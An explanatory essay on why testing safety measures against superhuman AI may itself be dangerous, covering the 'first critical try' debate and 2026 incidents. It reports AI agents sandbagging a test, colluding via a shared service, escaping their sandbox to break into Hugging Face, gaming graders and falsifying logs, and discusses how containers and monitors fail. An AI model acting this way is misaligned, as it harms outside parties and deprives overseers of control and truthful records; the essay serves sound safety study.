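# Testing safety measures against superhuman AI when the test itself may cause the harm

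## What an ordinary safety test relies on

How to test safety measures against superhuman AI is an open problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. A safety measure is anything people put in place to prevent that harm, whether a barrier around the system, a monitor that watches it, or a disposition its developers train into it. A superhuman system performs better than the best human experts, either in a particular domain such as chess or in all domains. Engineers usually come to trust a safety measure by testing it. This works most of the time, but less well when the system may be more capable than the people testing it, because a trial hard enough to show that the measure holds may, if the measure fails, cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Car safety, where testing does work, illustrates what a test normally relies on.

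### The crash test

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, rates new cars by crashing them. In its frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles an hour with two belted dummies in the front seats, one the size of an average man and one the size of a small woman. Engineers estimate the injuries to the head, neck, chest and thigh. The test simulates a head-on collision between two cars of similar weight. NHTSA runs frontal, side and rollover tests because most crashes on American roads are of these types.

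Such a test is informative, first of all, because the car behaves much as it will in use. A steel frame folds the same way in a test hall as on a highway. The match is imperfect, but people can check it against accident records. In AARP's *What Do Vehicle Safety Ratings Actually Mean?*, Joe Young of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit that issues its own ratings, says that a person is 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash in a car rated Good than in one rated Poor. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two groups of cars, but it would be surprising if the test measured nothing.

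An ordinary safety test relies on the product behaving the same way in the test as in use, and this condition can fail even with cars. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, describes the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which American regulators found that the company had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. The author guesses that regulators caught the trick because they could measure the same cars on ordinary roads and work out what the cheating software did.

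Another advantage of a crash test is that a failure destroys only one car and some dummies. If the tests miss a defect and it reaches the public, the worst case in the Cold Takes account is usually a handful of accidents and then a recall. The accidents harm the people in them, but everyone else survives and can learn from what happened.

Finally, engineers can repair the design and test it again, which is why a failed crash test is about as useful as a passed one. This condition depends on the other two. Engineers can't repair a design after a failure that takes away their means of repairing it. And if the object behaves differently in tests than in use, each round of repairs may only make it better at passing tests.

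Plenty of AI testing meets all three conditions. Developers can check whether a system transcribes speech reliably, or how often it produces abusive language, before they build it into a product. If the results are bad, they change something and test again.

### Barriers, monitors and trained dispositions

A locked medicine cabinet is a barrier that keeps a child away from the pills whatever the child wants. A shop camera is a monitor, and it stops someone only if a person looks at the picture, understands it and acts in time. A guide dog that ignores food on the pavement has a trained disposition, which its owner relies on in streets where no one has cleared the food away.

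AI developers use similar safety measures. The barriers include the closed computing environment in which developers test a system, called a test container or sandbox, and limits on which tools the system may use. The monitors include software that reads what a system writes and does, and people who review what the software flags. Refusing dangerous requests is a trained disposition. Developers usually combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training the company's GPT-6 Astra model to refuse requests for disallowed help with cyber-attacks, and widening the context that its monitoring systems take in for high-risk users. On OpenAI's own jailbreak evaluations, which try to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

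A measure sometimes gets credit in a test for safety that comes from somewhere else. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, makes this point. A system may fail to get past its safeguards because a hard barrier stops it, such as an air gap (the absence of any network connection), because detection catches it, or because it lacks the skill. The review's example of missing skill is an attack that spreads subtle bugs across several code repositories, where each bug looks harmless to a reviewer and the bugs can be exploited only in combination. Grey and Segerie judged that models of 2025 could not carry out such an attack. In test results, missing skill looks the same as a working safety measure, but the protection it provides disappears when a more capable model arrives.

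### Can it, would it, and does the measure hold?

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. These are separate questions, and whether a safety measure would stop the system if it tried to cause harm is a third. Knowing that the system is not inclined to cause harm does not tell us whether the safety measure would work.

Grey and Segerie divide AI evaluations into those of capabilities, propensities (what a system does by default) and control (whether safety measures still work when a system actively tries to defeat them). To test control, they recommend drawing out the system's full capabilities and its worst propensities together. A common way to do this is red-teaming, in which people or AI systems act as adversaries and try to make a system or safety measure fail.

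AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls determining whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. CNAS (2026), from a Washington think tank, similarly describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems pursue intended objectives. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from another Washington think tank, uses "misaligned" more loosely for any behaviour that diverges from what developers or users wanted, even advising someone to walk to a car wash. The narrower sense matters more for testing, because a system that merely makes mistakes will not look for gaps in a barrier.

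Ability and misalignment can each occur without the other. As CSIS notes in the second part of the same series, a model may obediently help a malicious user do something terrible, and a model may break rules in an attempt to be helpful. The two can also be hard to tell apart from a test score. In research by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo that CSIS describes, a model taking a chemistry test saw a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and it reasoned that it should answer only some questions correctly. Researchers call this sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. Anyone who saw only the score would have mistaken the model's unwillingness for inability.

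OpenAI's 91.5% measures how well a disposition holds up against people who ask for forbidden help. Even if the figure is correct, it is little evidence of what Astra would do for reasons of its own. Years of trouble-free use are evidence of a system's tendencies in that kind of use, but no evidence about a barrier the system never pushed against. When the safety measure is a trained disposition, asking whether it holds is the same as asking what the system would do.

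### Superhuman at what?

The results of 2026 are easier to understand if we ask whether AI is superhuman one domain at a time. Until recently, it was reasonable to treat superhuman AI as a single future event, with AI either superhuman or not.

The change was clearest in cyberattacks. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended network, but AISI found that it could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment. AISI reported that by May a newer version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

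According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two models had solved it in every completed run, although its builders had planted no route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The models began without login credentials and had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the main administrator account in the company's research network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

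These results show what the models can do under particular conditions. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a configuration mistake also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test didn't compare the models with the best human attackers, so it can't settle whether they are superhuman at such attacks. Other tests suggest that their ability is uneven. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard and none of those graded Elite on FrontierCyber, a set of attack challenges on real software and hardware.

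Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants rated their agreement with a policy stance, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash bonuses. Relative to a control group that chatted about something neutral, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

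The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. When the researchers limited its messages to about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, it tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. So AI is superhuman at persuasion by text when it runs at full speed. This claim is narrower than the headline but still large, because chatbots outside experiments aren't made to wait.

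Some AI abilities have become hard to measure. METR, which estimates how long AI systems can work unaided, tried and failed to produce an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tests can still find the limits of other abilities. CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage biology procedure, though the trial used models from mid-2025 and newer ones might do better.

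### What each measure loses

Testing a safety measure becomes a problem when the AI system is much better than its testers at whatever the measure has to withstand. If a system is brilliant at biology but hopeless at hacking, testing a software barrier against it is still about as informative as a crash test.

A failed test of a barrier meant to contain a superhuman AI could cause the harm the barrier is supposed to prevent. Like a car, the barrier will work the same way during a test as at any other time if testers reproduce it faithfully. But to learn whether it holds against a given system, they have to let that system try to get through, and if it succeeds, it has escaped. During a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models got out and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

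Repair is the weak point when testing a monitor. A wrecked car can be inspected, but a monitor that misses something leaves no sign of the miss, so nobody knows what to fix. Testers can plant bad behaviour and count how much of it the monitor catches, but they can only plant behaviour they can think of. Where the monitor includes a person, Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a misaligned system could sway its auditors.

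The most basic condition of an ordinary safety test is that the tested object behaves as it will in use. A test of an AI system's trained disposition can't rely on this, because the system might recognise the test and behave well only there. Volkswagen's engines did the same, but an AI system could do it without any engineer having planned it. The Cold Takes essay points out that Volkswagen was probably exposed by tests in real use and by the discovery of the cheating software, and that both may be missing here. Testers shouldn't give a system a real opportunity to disempower people just to see what it does, and they may not understand its workings well enough to find the equivalent of the cheating software.

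Deception also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If developers retrain a system that has been deceiving them and then catch it less often, it may have become more honest or just better at not getting caught. The essay compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean for years because his doping was so well hidden.

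## The argument that an informative test must also be a dangerous one

The worry that a failed test of a barrier would let the AI escape goes back at least to 2016, when no AI system was capable enough to pose much danger. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how to build a container for testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across many domains, when the testers don't yet know what it can do or what its goals are.

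The main example is an AI whose only aim is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number the game's memory can hold. A capable AI might find the same bugs. If the software around the game can record a higher score, the AI has a reason to look for bugs there too. It could end up running code on the server, where it might discover the internet. Such a system could try to escape without being given that goal, because escaping is a good way to score points.

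Babcock and colleagues expected many AGIs to develop goals about the tests themselves. A system that knows about a test will probably want to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested for, and will probably want control of the test environment. They therefore concluded that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". No software available at the time met all their requirements for a container, which included logs the system can't alter and tripwires it can't inspect, but they thought developers could make considerable progress by layering existing techniques.

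Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in another 2016 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. He wrote that while AI is at human level, a person can test a safety measure by attacking it in the role of the AI. Beyond that level, he saw no way to run such a test with existing technology, and he added that only one test run would ever be possible anyway. Software companies often release unfinished products to volunteers who report the bugs, but a single failure with a superintelligence, a system far better than humans in nearly every domain, could leave no one alive to report it.

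### One try

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, which MIRI published on its site, he wrote that people might well manage to align an AGI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worried that they would have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time a safety measure must hold against a system able to cause irreversible harm if the measure fails. Yudkowsky has human extinction in mind, but the reasoning also applies to smaller irreversible harms.

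Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, tries to clarify what "one try" means. A shoe company can make many bad pairs of shoes before it makes a good one, but it usually gets only one try at being a successful startup because its money eventually runs out. Similarly, developers can run thousands of experiments on AI systems but get only one attempt at the whole project of building a superintelligence that doesn't kill them.

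Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the same project into two periods in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the first period, called Before, no AI system or group of systems could kill everyone if it preferred to. In the second, called After, at least one could. Developers have to work out their alignment techniques Before, and the techniques have to work After. The supplement compares this to making your co-worker Bob mock dictator of your town to decide whether he should be dictator of your country. His good behaviour in the town is weak evidence, since the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out.

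### The four premises

All of this was written with trained dispositions mostly in mind, but the argument also applies to barriers and monitors. In general terms it has four premises:

1. A measure's success against systems that can't or don't seriously try to defeat it does not show that it will hold against a system that can and does.
2. To show that it will hold, testers have to give such a system a real chance to defeat it.
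3. If the measure then fails, the harm may be irreversible.
4. Nothing the testers learned earlier settles whether the measure will hold.

If all four are true, testers can't find out whether the measure holds without risking the harm it is meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues based a 2024 policy proposal on a similar argument. The measure might still hold, and the system might never attack it, but testers have no safe way to know either in advance.

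More informative tests tend to be more dangerous. Suppose testers think a barrier is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and a sound barrier always passes. If a weak AI system would miss a flaw 90% of the time, the test carries a 5% risk of escape, and a pass raises the testers' confidence that the barrier is sound from 50% to only about 53%. If a stronger system would miss a flaw only 10% of the time, the risk of escape is 45%, and a pass raises their confidence to about 91%.

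These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Passing a test is good evidence only if a flawed barrier would probably have failed it, and here failing means that something gets out. Repeating the easy test a hundred times won't help much if the weak system misses the same flaw every time. Critics of the argument have suggested two ways to avoid this problem. One is a test that a flawed barrier would fail without letting anything dangerous out, and the other is evidence from another source that is good enough to make the dangerous test unnecessary.

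### Weak systems and strong ones

The first premise is hard to deny. Testing a safety measure only on systems too weak to defeat it gives little evidence that it would hold against a stronger one, just as keeping sheep behind a fence gives little evidence that it would hold a goat. Critics object that AI developers don't move from weak systems to strong ones overnight. If abilities grow gradually, testers will see some systems partly defeat a measure before any system can defeat it completely.

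In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that the book relies on premises it doesn't fully explain. In a later comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew some of her wording about sudden take-offs but maintained that the book's scenario needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it. Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a technique to make one big leap from low intelligence to high, because developers keep training as intelligence increases. A 2014 forum post, *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, predicted that the first AGI would be "a Chicago Pile, not a Trinity", meaning that it would resemble the first nuclear reactor, which its builders could control, rather than the first atomic bomb.

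Gradual growth gives people a chance to learn only if they learn fast enough. Yudkowsky's example is the French defence against Germany in 1940. France had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, and expected any army coming through the forested Ardennes to need at least three days and probably a week. The Germans got through faster. They crossed the border gradually, one battalion after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between battalions. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues more generally that even if failures progress continuously from ones you can observe to ones that kill the observer, you still have to generalise from the first kind to the second.

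The disagreement is partly about speed, and the evidence on that is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but GPT-6 Astra then solved it in every completed run. That doesn't look like a series of partial failures that gave testers time to prepare. On the other hand, AISI learned this from a simulation, which is the kind of warning that Collier and Christiano expect. Christiano may also have become less confident that growth will be slow. According to a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he recently gave only a 40% chance to a slow take-off, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This report is second-hand and shouldn't carry much weight.

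Speed matters less if the systems that could almost defeat a measure don't try. A system that can judge its own chances has no reason to attack a barrier while it expects to fail, so testers see no partial failures. Sam Marks, an AI researcher who wrote up his disagreements with the 2022 list, still expects some early warning, because systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it. Christiano adds that developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hide what they can do. His point is persuasive about ability but less so about intentions, since a system can do impressive work for years without revealing what it would do given an opportunity.

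A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover wouldn't also have only one try. It might, if people responded to a failed attempt by making another one impossible, though another commenter doubted that they would. The reader's point seems right to me as a description of the stakes, but it doesn't refute the first premise, because a measure that no capable system has attacked remains untested, whatever a system would risk by attacking it.

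### Staging the chance

The obvious way to make a dangerous test harmless is to let the system attack something that doesn't matter. When the test is of a barrier, this can work without any pretence. Babcock and colleagues proposed containers built in layers, where a system can attack an outer layer only after breaking through the inner ones, and alarms tell the developers to shut it down before it gets further. The system has a real chance to defeat the innermost layer, and if it succeeds, the testers learn that the layer can be broken without anything getting out.

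However, this only tests the inner layers. Nobody can give a system a real chance to defeat the outermost layer without risking an escape, because nothing beyond that layer contains the system. Testers can add another layer around it, but then the new layer is untested. Layers still lower the risk because the system has to defeat all of them, especially when a flaw in one is unlikely to come with a flaw in the next. The configuration mistake in AISI's Zero Energy range is a reminder that people can get several layers wrong at once.

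Testers could also ask a superhuman system to attack the barrier and report what it finds. This would be an excellent test if they could already trust the system to stop at the right point and report honestly, but that trust is what they are trying to establish.

Trained dispositions are harder to test, because the testers also want to know how the system views its situation. Testers could make a weaker AI believe that it has a chance to seize power, and see whether it takes that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could do this, and could even train the AI not to take the bait, but they object that the result applies to AIs gullible enough to be fooled. An AI that has been told about a weapon is in a different position from one that built the weapon and understands it in detail.

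They also consider a more ambitious version, in which researchers understand an AI's mind well enough to recreate the state it would be in if it really could take over. That would be a good test if the researchers' theory of its mind were correct, but only a real opportunity to take over could fully check the theory. This is a strong objection to the claim that a staged chance can prove a disposition will hold, but a weaker one to the claim that staged chances can catch bad dispositions, since an AI that tries to take over in a staged test has given the testers important evidence. Experiments are needed to find out how convincing the staging can be.

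### How bad a failed test could be

A test normally involves a few copies of a system, running for hours or days while people watch. In ordinary use, the same system may run in millions of copies with access to the internet, email and money. A failure during a test would therefore probably do less damage than the same failure after release. This is a good reason to test a system before releasing it, but it doesn't settle whether the test itself is safe.

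*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which the United States set off its first full-scale thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused a disputed number of deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The remote site and the planning limited the harm, but both relied on a wrong estimate of the bomb's power. AI testers similarly choose containers based on an estimate of the system's intelligence, which is why Babcock and colleagues wanted containers that would stay secure even if a system is significantly more intelligent than expected.

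Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* ties the first critical try, where a failure would be irreversible, to the moment when AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. A single system might have this advantage alone, or a group might have it if its members could coordinate. Many systems might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if each sought power during the same period, whether short or long.

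These cases call for different precautions. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over. A system that escaped from a test could then still do a lot of harm, but people could respond and try again. Preventing a group of systems from being able to take over together is harder, because defending against one superintelligent hacker will probably require other superintelligent systems, which could join the attack. He suggests making it difficult for AI systems to coordinate, though he doubts this would work with highly superintelligent ones. Power-seeking spread over a long period is easier to deal with, because people have more time to notice and correct it.

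Yudkowsky answers that arranging the world in this way is another plan that has to work the first time. He compares it to putting wings on an aeroplane, which still has weight and will fall if the wings fail. He is right that the plan could fail, but if it worked, it would make a failed test less harmful. The dispute is then about how likely the plan is to work, and the comparison doesn't help settle that, because aeroplane wings rarely fail.

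For the systems of 2026, the third premise is true only in a limited sense. The July break-in at Hugging Face harmed another company but also gave developers a failure to learn from. Yampolskiy wrote that people either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or they don't, with nothing in between. This may be true of a system that could take over the world, but AI could fail seriously many times before reaching that level, in ways that people would survive.

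### Whether earlier evidence is enough

Most of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his named critics concerns the fourth premise. Christiano accuses him of conflating two claims, that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about alignment before it. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second. He says researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding AI systems' inner workings, and unanswered theoretical questions, and can make progress on all of them by ordinary trial and error. Marks likewise complained that talk of a "first critical try" plays down the value of noncritical tries.

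Yudkowsky says that this is a misreading. He argues that France did learn from the First World War, and that the Maginot Line would have won that war easily, but that France hadn't learned enough about the next one. Some readers think he invited the misunderstanding, but his 2022 list allowed that people could "gather all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems. The two sides agree on the central point that there is something to learn, and that it may or may not be enough.

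In a comment on the 2026 essay, Marks restated his view that at each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. He expects that what people do beforehand with weaker systems can substantially change the overall probability of catastrophe. This preparation includes alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting weaker AIs to do useful safety work. Yudkowsky, he says, often points out ways in which preparation can fail but seldom engages with the most plausible reasons for expecting it to help. Another commenter described the dispute as a quantitative one about how much of what people learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, and noted that the essay doesn't contain arguments that could settle this.

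Carlsmith separates the claim that there is only one critical try from the claim that it will probably go badly. Every sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People also landed on the moon on the first try, because they had practised in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one. Carlsmith therefore thinks much of the worry depends on whether developers can find settings similar enough to the one that matters. His main reason for doubt is that AI systems may be actively working against attempts to learn about their motives.

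The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the history of physics to show how a great deal of evidence can mislead. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions in a thousand domains, but it would fail for a payload sent between the stars at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused permission for the launch because of that discrepancy would have been correct, even though the decision would have looked absurd. The supplement adds that alignment researchers don't have anything as good as Newton's theory. Yudkowsky makes the same point by noting that lending someone ten dollars doesn't tell you whether to trust them with a billion.

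These examples show that evidence from safe conditions can fail to carry over to dangerous ones, but they don't show how often that happens. Newton's mechanics also held up well enough in new conditions to get people to the moon. The conclusion depends largely on which example is chosen, which may be why the two sides have exchanged so many.

Reviewers of the book have also found that it states its conclusion more strongly than its argument supports. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, but finds the steps from that claim to the book's unqualified title dubious. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that he favours trying many approaches at once, and that he was arguing against people much more confident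 of ruin, not those who put its chance at 10%.

Christiano concedes that developers will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so product failures won't force them to solve it. He concludes that people will have to rely more than usual on careful reasoning and less on feedback from failures. But he thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions and not so much harder for scientists.

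The fourth premise is true if "settles" means "proves". But crash tests don't prove that a car is safe, and people still drive because the remaining risk is small compared with the benefit. The conclusion that nobody should run a superhuman system requires the stronger claim that earlier evidence can't make the risk small enough. How small that is depends on the harm. A 1% chance that a safety measure fails might be tolerable if the result is a recall but would be intolerable if it is extinction. The premise is therefore strongest for a system that is superhuman across all domains, because the harm would be greatest and evidence from weaker systems is least likely to apply.

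### A car, two space probes and a reactor

Car crash tests fit the first two premises, because the crash is real and nothing gentler would show how the car protects its passengers. The tests are still safe, because the damage stays inside the test hall. AI testers would like an equivalent of the test hall, but theirs would have to contain a system that might try to escape, which a car doesn't do.

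NHTSA can also concentrate on the most common types of crash because crashes aren't deliberately aimed at a car's weakest point, whereas an adversary's attacks are. A barrier that stops 99 common kinds of attack therefore isn't 99% effective if the system behind it can look for the hundredth.

Space probes are hard to test because engineers can't fully reproduce the conditions of spaceflight on Earth. Yudkowsky describes NASA's Mars Observer, which launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines during the weightless voyage and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could spin the probe in a centrifuge and put it in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't keep it weightless for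 eleven months on Earth. NASA also understood the physics involved far better than anyone understands how AI systems think.

The other probe Yudkowsky discusses, Viking 1, could accept software updates by radio after it landed on Mars. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact. Developers who plan to correct a misbehaving AI by retraining it or shutting it down face a similar problem, because their plan works only as long as the means of correction does. One commenter replied that the Viking engineers could have caught the mistake before they sent the update. That is probably true, but many mistakes that could be caught beforehand still happen.

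But Viking 1 had by then worked on Mars for six years, so the probes are also evidence that people sometimes succeed at projects they can't repeat. Losing a probe was also much less serious, since NASA could build another. Unlike NASA, AI testers can make exact copies of a system and run them under the same conditions as often as they like. Babcock and colleagues made this a requirement for a good container, so that researchers could reproduce a system's odd behaviour and study it. But AI testers also face a problem that NASA didn't, because an AI may behave differently when it is being watched.

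The accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 began with a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could keep the cooling pumps running until the backup generators took over. To run the test they disabled some of the reactor's protections, and its power fell to an unstable level. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

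According to an anonymous commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who cites no documents, at least two people had worked out in classified reports how a reactor of this type could explode in these circumstances. The authorities considered a fix too expensive, so the manuals instead forbade operators to approach those conditions. To tell how close they were, the operators needed a value that the control room didn't display and that a computer in another building had to calculate.

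Chernobyl resembles AI testing in uncomfortable ways. Testers often turn off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, as AISI did on Zero Energy, so they run the system in a more dangerous state than its users ever will. At Chernobyl, the people running the test were also in charge of safety, and the measure meant as a last resort made things worse. The case gives reason to doubt that expert supervision makes a test safe.

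The Chernobyl test is still a poor illustration of the full argument. The engineers were testing the turbine, but the reactor exploded, and they could have learned what they wanted to know with the reactor in a safer state. The test was dangerous because of how they ran it, whereas the claim about superhuman AI is that a sufficiently informative test would be dangerous even if the testers ran it well. The reactor also had no aims and wasn't waiting for a chance to cause harm. After the 1986 accident, engineers modified the other reactors of the same design, which they could do because they still controlled them.

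## Tests in 2026 that harmed outsiders

Like the Chernobyl test, several AI tests in 2026 did damage that had little to do with what the testers wanted to learn. In most of them, a model being tested for hacking ability attacked computers whose owners knew nothing about the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed such cases in the summer, and a smaller company, Trajectory Labs, had one in the autumn. The damage was to computer systems and data, and most of it was minor.

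### Why testers switch safeguards off

AI products normally include classifiers, software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Testers usually switch them off when measuring a model's hacking ability, because otherwise a low score may only mean that a classifier blocked some requests. Switching them off also lets developers see what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers, and so how strong the classifiers have to be. Some testers also give the model internet access, since a human attacker would have it.

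Each copy of a model is more dangerous in a test without classifiers or monitors than in ordinary use, because the test relies almost entirely on its container. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a post about its own cases, Anthropic accepts that measuring ability this way is safe only if the container is good enough.

OpenAI also let models reason for far longer in some tests than its products allow, and found that the models that worked longer were more likely to probe the container. After its July incident, the company measured how often models attacked computers outside the scope of a hacking test. Giving the models the software and instructions that its products use could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but it would be surprising if the safeguards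 made no difference.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an experimental model that it had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release. OpenAI had removed the classifiers, the product instructions and the software that reviews risky actions. The container was supposed to keep the models off the internet and keep agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on their own) separate. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

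According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began two months earlier, during training. In May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents then began using the service as a message board too. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time.

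On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI's responders did not find signs of a takeover until after the crash. They then took the service offline, blocked the flaws they knew about, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again by the next day.

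Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They started with login details that some of its users had accidentally left exposed online. They then ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

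Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff back to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, nine days after the break-in began and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June.

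OpenAI now uses a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") for signs of misconduct. The monitor wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI's staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue. A more relevant change is that OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

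The company has also restricted network access from its research systems, put risky code behind two separate layers of network controls, and begun using its own models to look for weaknesses in its containers. It stopped all work with the experimental model and its derivatives on 25 July.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at its offices investigating how its agents had behaved. They were Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

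Many of the agents were working on tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. An agent that couldn't solve its task looked for a way to fool the program that graded it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer the grader was looking for, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also read their logs and reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them understand how the grader worked.

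OpenAI's report describes the agents slightly differently, as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. If Wijk and colleagues are right that the agents already had the answers and were trying to defeat the check on how they had obtained them, the episode is more relevant to safety testing.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds and unethical but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to learn something useful to the others.

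At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own logs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if they refer to different logs. In the cases the investigators saw, agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people, and most made no effort to hide their reasoning, so a monitor that reads it might have caught them.

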